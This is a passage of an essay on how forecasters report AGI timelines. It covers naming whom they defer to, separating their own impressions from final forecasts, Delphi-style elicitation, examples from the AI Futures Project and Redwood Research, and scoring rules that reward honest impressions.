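Clarke's 2022 post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* focuses on naming the people one defers to. None of its sample answers gives separate numbers for the speaker's own impression and final forecast, but each prevents a mistake. If ten people say they defer to Cotra, a listener knows to count her view once. A speaker who got 2030 from Bio Anchors adds that they thought about it for 30 minutes and haven't read enough of the report to know whether they accept its assumptions. A speaker who has no independent view and doesn't know whom to defer to can say so, which keeps listeners from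 mistaking a guess for an opinion.

One commenter followed the advice, saying that Matthew Barnett had moved their timeline later and that Yudkowsky, among others, had moved it earlier. Another had often asked people who they were deferring to and rarely got an answer.

*Tools for deferring gracefully*, an online essay, recommends that people name their sources and that anyone who updates on others' opinions also share the probability they held before. Naming a source helps listeners discard bad information. If people who repeated the 2050s date had said it came from Cotra's report, anyone who learned that the report's rate of algorithmic progress was too low could have discounted every repetition at once. The essay also suggests that people say what would make them stop deferring to someone, and that a person who can't defend a borrowed view refer critics to whoever it came from.

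An employer's planning assumption can be mistaken for an employee's own impression or final forecast. If an organisation plans for AGI in 2030 so that its teams can coordinate, an employee might repeat "2030" to friends without ever having assessed the date or even believing it. Saying "we plan for 2030 at work" would prevent the misunderstanding.

### Collecting estimates before people talk

Someone who reports their own impression after months of discussion is partly reconstructing it from memory. Structured methods avoid this by collecting the first estimates before anyone talks. In the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed during the Cold War, panel members submit estimates anonymously. A facilitator sends back a summary of the answers, often with reasons, and the members revise their estimates in one or more further rounds. In an estimate-talk-estimate protocol, people estimate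 privately, discuss the question openly, and then estimate privately again.

In 1999, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments on Delphi. In 12 studies, Delphi panels did better than the average of people who never interacted; they did worse in two and tied in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they did better in five studies, worse in one and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured methods. In a 1973 experiment by David Gustafson and colleagues, groups that talked between their two private estimates did best, and groups that only exchanged written estimates did worst.

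Many of these experiments asked students questions with known answers, so they are a weak guide to forecasting AGI. A structured process also can't remove an error that all participants share from the first round. Even after discussion, the combined forecasts from the 2022 tournament were no more accurate than extrapolating past trends.

The stronger reason to use these methods for timelines is that they record people's estimates before discussion. If A, B, C and the reader had taken part in an estimate-talk-estimate session, the facilitator would have had their 80%, 30%, 10% and 20% in writing, whatever they said afterwards. The Future of Humanity Institute's staff did something similar in 2017, when they drew their distributions without seeing one another's. A second round after discussion would have shown how much they changed one another's forecasts.

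### What timeline forecasters publish

The AI Futures Project regularly publishes more than one number per person. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues each chose settings for a shared model and then adjusted its output to get an all-things-considered forecast. The main milestone was an automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Halstead thought the model's output was overconfident, and lowered the chance of reaching the milestone by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. In January 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, Lifland's median for an automated coder was about a year and a half later than the model's. Lifland's median for AI that beats top experts at virtually everything was about a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model left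 out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy.

Halstead and Lifland were mainly correcting faults in the model, not deferring to other people, so these pairs aren't quite an impression and a final forecast. A commenter on Lewis's essay, describing how people talked at MIRI, suggested separating the output of a person's model, their judgement after allowing for the model's faults, and their judgement after also weighing what their peers think. A reader who wants to pool forecasts needs the second, which the project doesn't publish separately.

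Forecasters can also defer to others when they choose the model's settings. One of the project's methods extrapolates how much faster AI makes software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that they were working twice as fast as they would without AI and would be working 20 times as fast when the automated coder arrived. The gain over normal speed would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings. Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied a doubling about every 3.6 months. Lifland and colleagues explain that Kokotajlo used five months because he was partly deferring to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought the growth was slower. The automated coder arrives in May 2028 with a five-month doubling time and in late November 2027 with a 3.6-month one.

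If Kokotajlo would otherwise have used 3.6 months, deference moved this method's date by about six months. A reader who averaged his date with Lifland's would count part of Lifland's opinion twice. But Kokotajlo said which setting he changed, in which direction and because of whom, so the reader can change it back to 3.6 months and recalculate. This explanation is more useful than a second median, which would show the size of the gap but not its cause.

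In November, Lifland and colleagues again listed their own forecasts apart from each method's date, but those forecasts are hard to separate because they all rely on METR's report.

In a 2026 Redwood Research post, Greenblatt set his forecast next to Cotra's. Both forecast when AI research would reach "parity", the point at which a company would lose less by firing its human researchers than by going back to 2020-era AI. He expected it in early 2031, and she expected it in early 2030. He didn't say whether her forecast had influenced his. He warned that his numbers were unstable and had moved noticeably later in the previous week after he thought about them more. Given that much movement in a week, a one-year gap between two people's medians is weak evidence that they disagree.

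The forecaster who commented on Ord's essay came closest to reporting the effect of deference. Deferring made that forecaster's median slightly later, but it also widened the distribution, which raised the chance of a very early arrival. Reporting only the two medians would have hidden the second effect. Forecasters who report an impression and a final forecast should therefore give at least three points for each, such as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. The AI Futures Project already does this for its final forecasts.

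### What a better format could fix

An impression is never wholly independent, because people learn most of their arguments from others and may trust the speaker more than the argument. A partly independent number is still useful. Suppose a tenth of B's impression and a tenth of C's came from A. A reader who pooled the impressions would then give A 30% of the weight, which is much closer to the intended 25% than the 50% that A gets from the final forecasts. Forecasters can also list the reports they have read and the people they have talked to, so that readers can judge how much two impressions overlap.

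The two numbers also tend to merge. Several commenters on Aird's post doubted that anyone could keep them apart for long. One suggested that people who mainly contribute by sharing opinions should train themselves to ignore testimony to some extent, even though this would make their beliefs less useful for their own decisions. A simpler remedy is to write down a dated impression before reading anyone else's forecast, and to record each later change and the reason for it at the time. Forecasters can otherwise forget the reasons, as Lifland did for some medians that had moved.

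Readers may quote the wrong number even when it is labeled. When the AI Futures Project launched its model's website, the default dates came from Lifland's settings, as explained at the top left of the page. Four newspapers still presented those dates as Kokotajlo's view. The project then made Kokotajlo's settings the default, which worked around the mistake by showing reporters the dates they were looking for.

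Forecasters could give the general public one headline number, either their own impression or their final forecast, and put the other in a table for people who pool forecasts. Lewis would make the impression the headline. For timelines, the final forecast seems better, because many readers will plan their careers around the headline and few will average it with other forecasts.

The hardest problem is that a bold impression can attract attention without penalty. Suppose a forecaster gives an impression of 90% that a milestone will arrive by 2028 and a final forecast of 40%. If it arrives, she can point to the 90%, which earns a Brier score of 0.01. If it doesn't, she can point to the 40%, which earns 0.16. Either way, she appears to beat someone who always says 50% and scores 0.25, even if she knows nothing. The same trick works with a 10% impression and a 60% final forecast.

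Scoring both numbers every time would stop this, but it would also tempt forecasters to misreport their impressions. Suppose C's own impression is 10%, but C believes 35% after hearing the others. If the impression will be scored, C can expect a better score by reporting it as 35%, and the group never learns of the 10%.

Scoring each impression by how much it improves the group's average would remove that temptation. The other three impressions are 80%, 30% and 20%. If C reports 10%, the average is 35%, which is what C believes. If C reports 35%, the average is 41%, which C thinks is too high, so C does best by reporting 10%. This relies on C agreeing that the four impressions deserve equal weight, and on questions that resolve within a year or two. The method could reward honest impressions about next year's benchmark scores, but an impression about AGI couldn't be scored until AGI arrived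 or the date in the question had passed.
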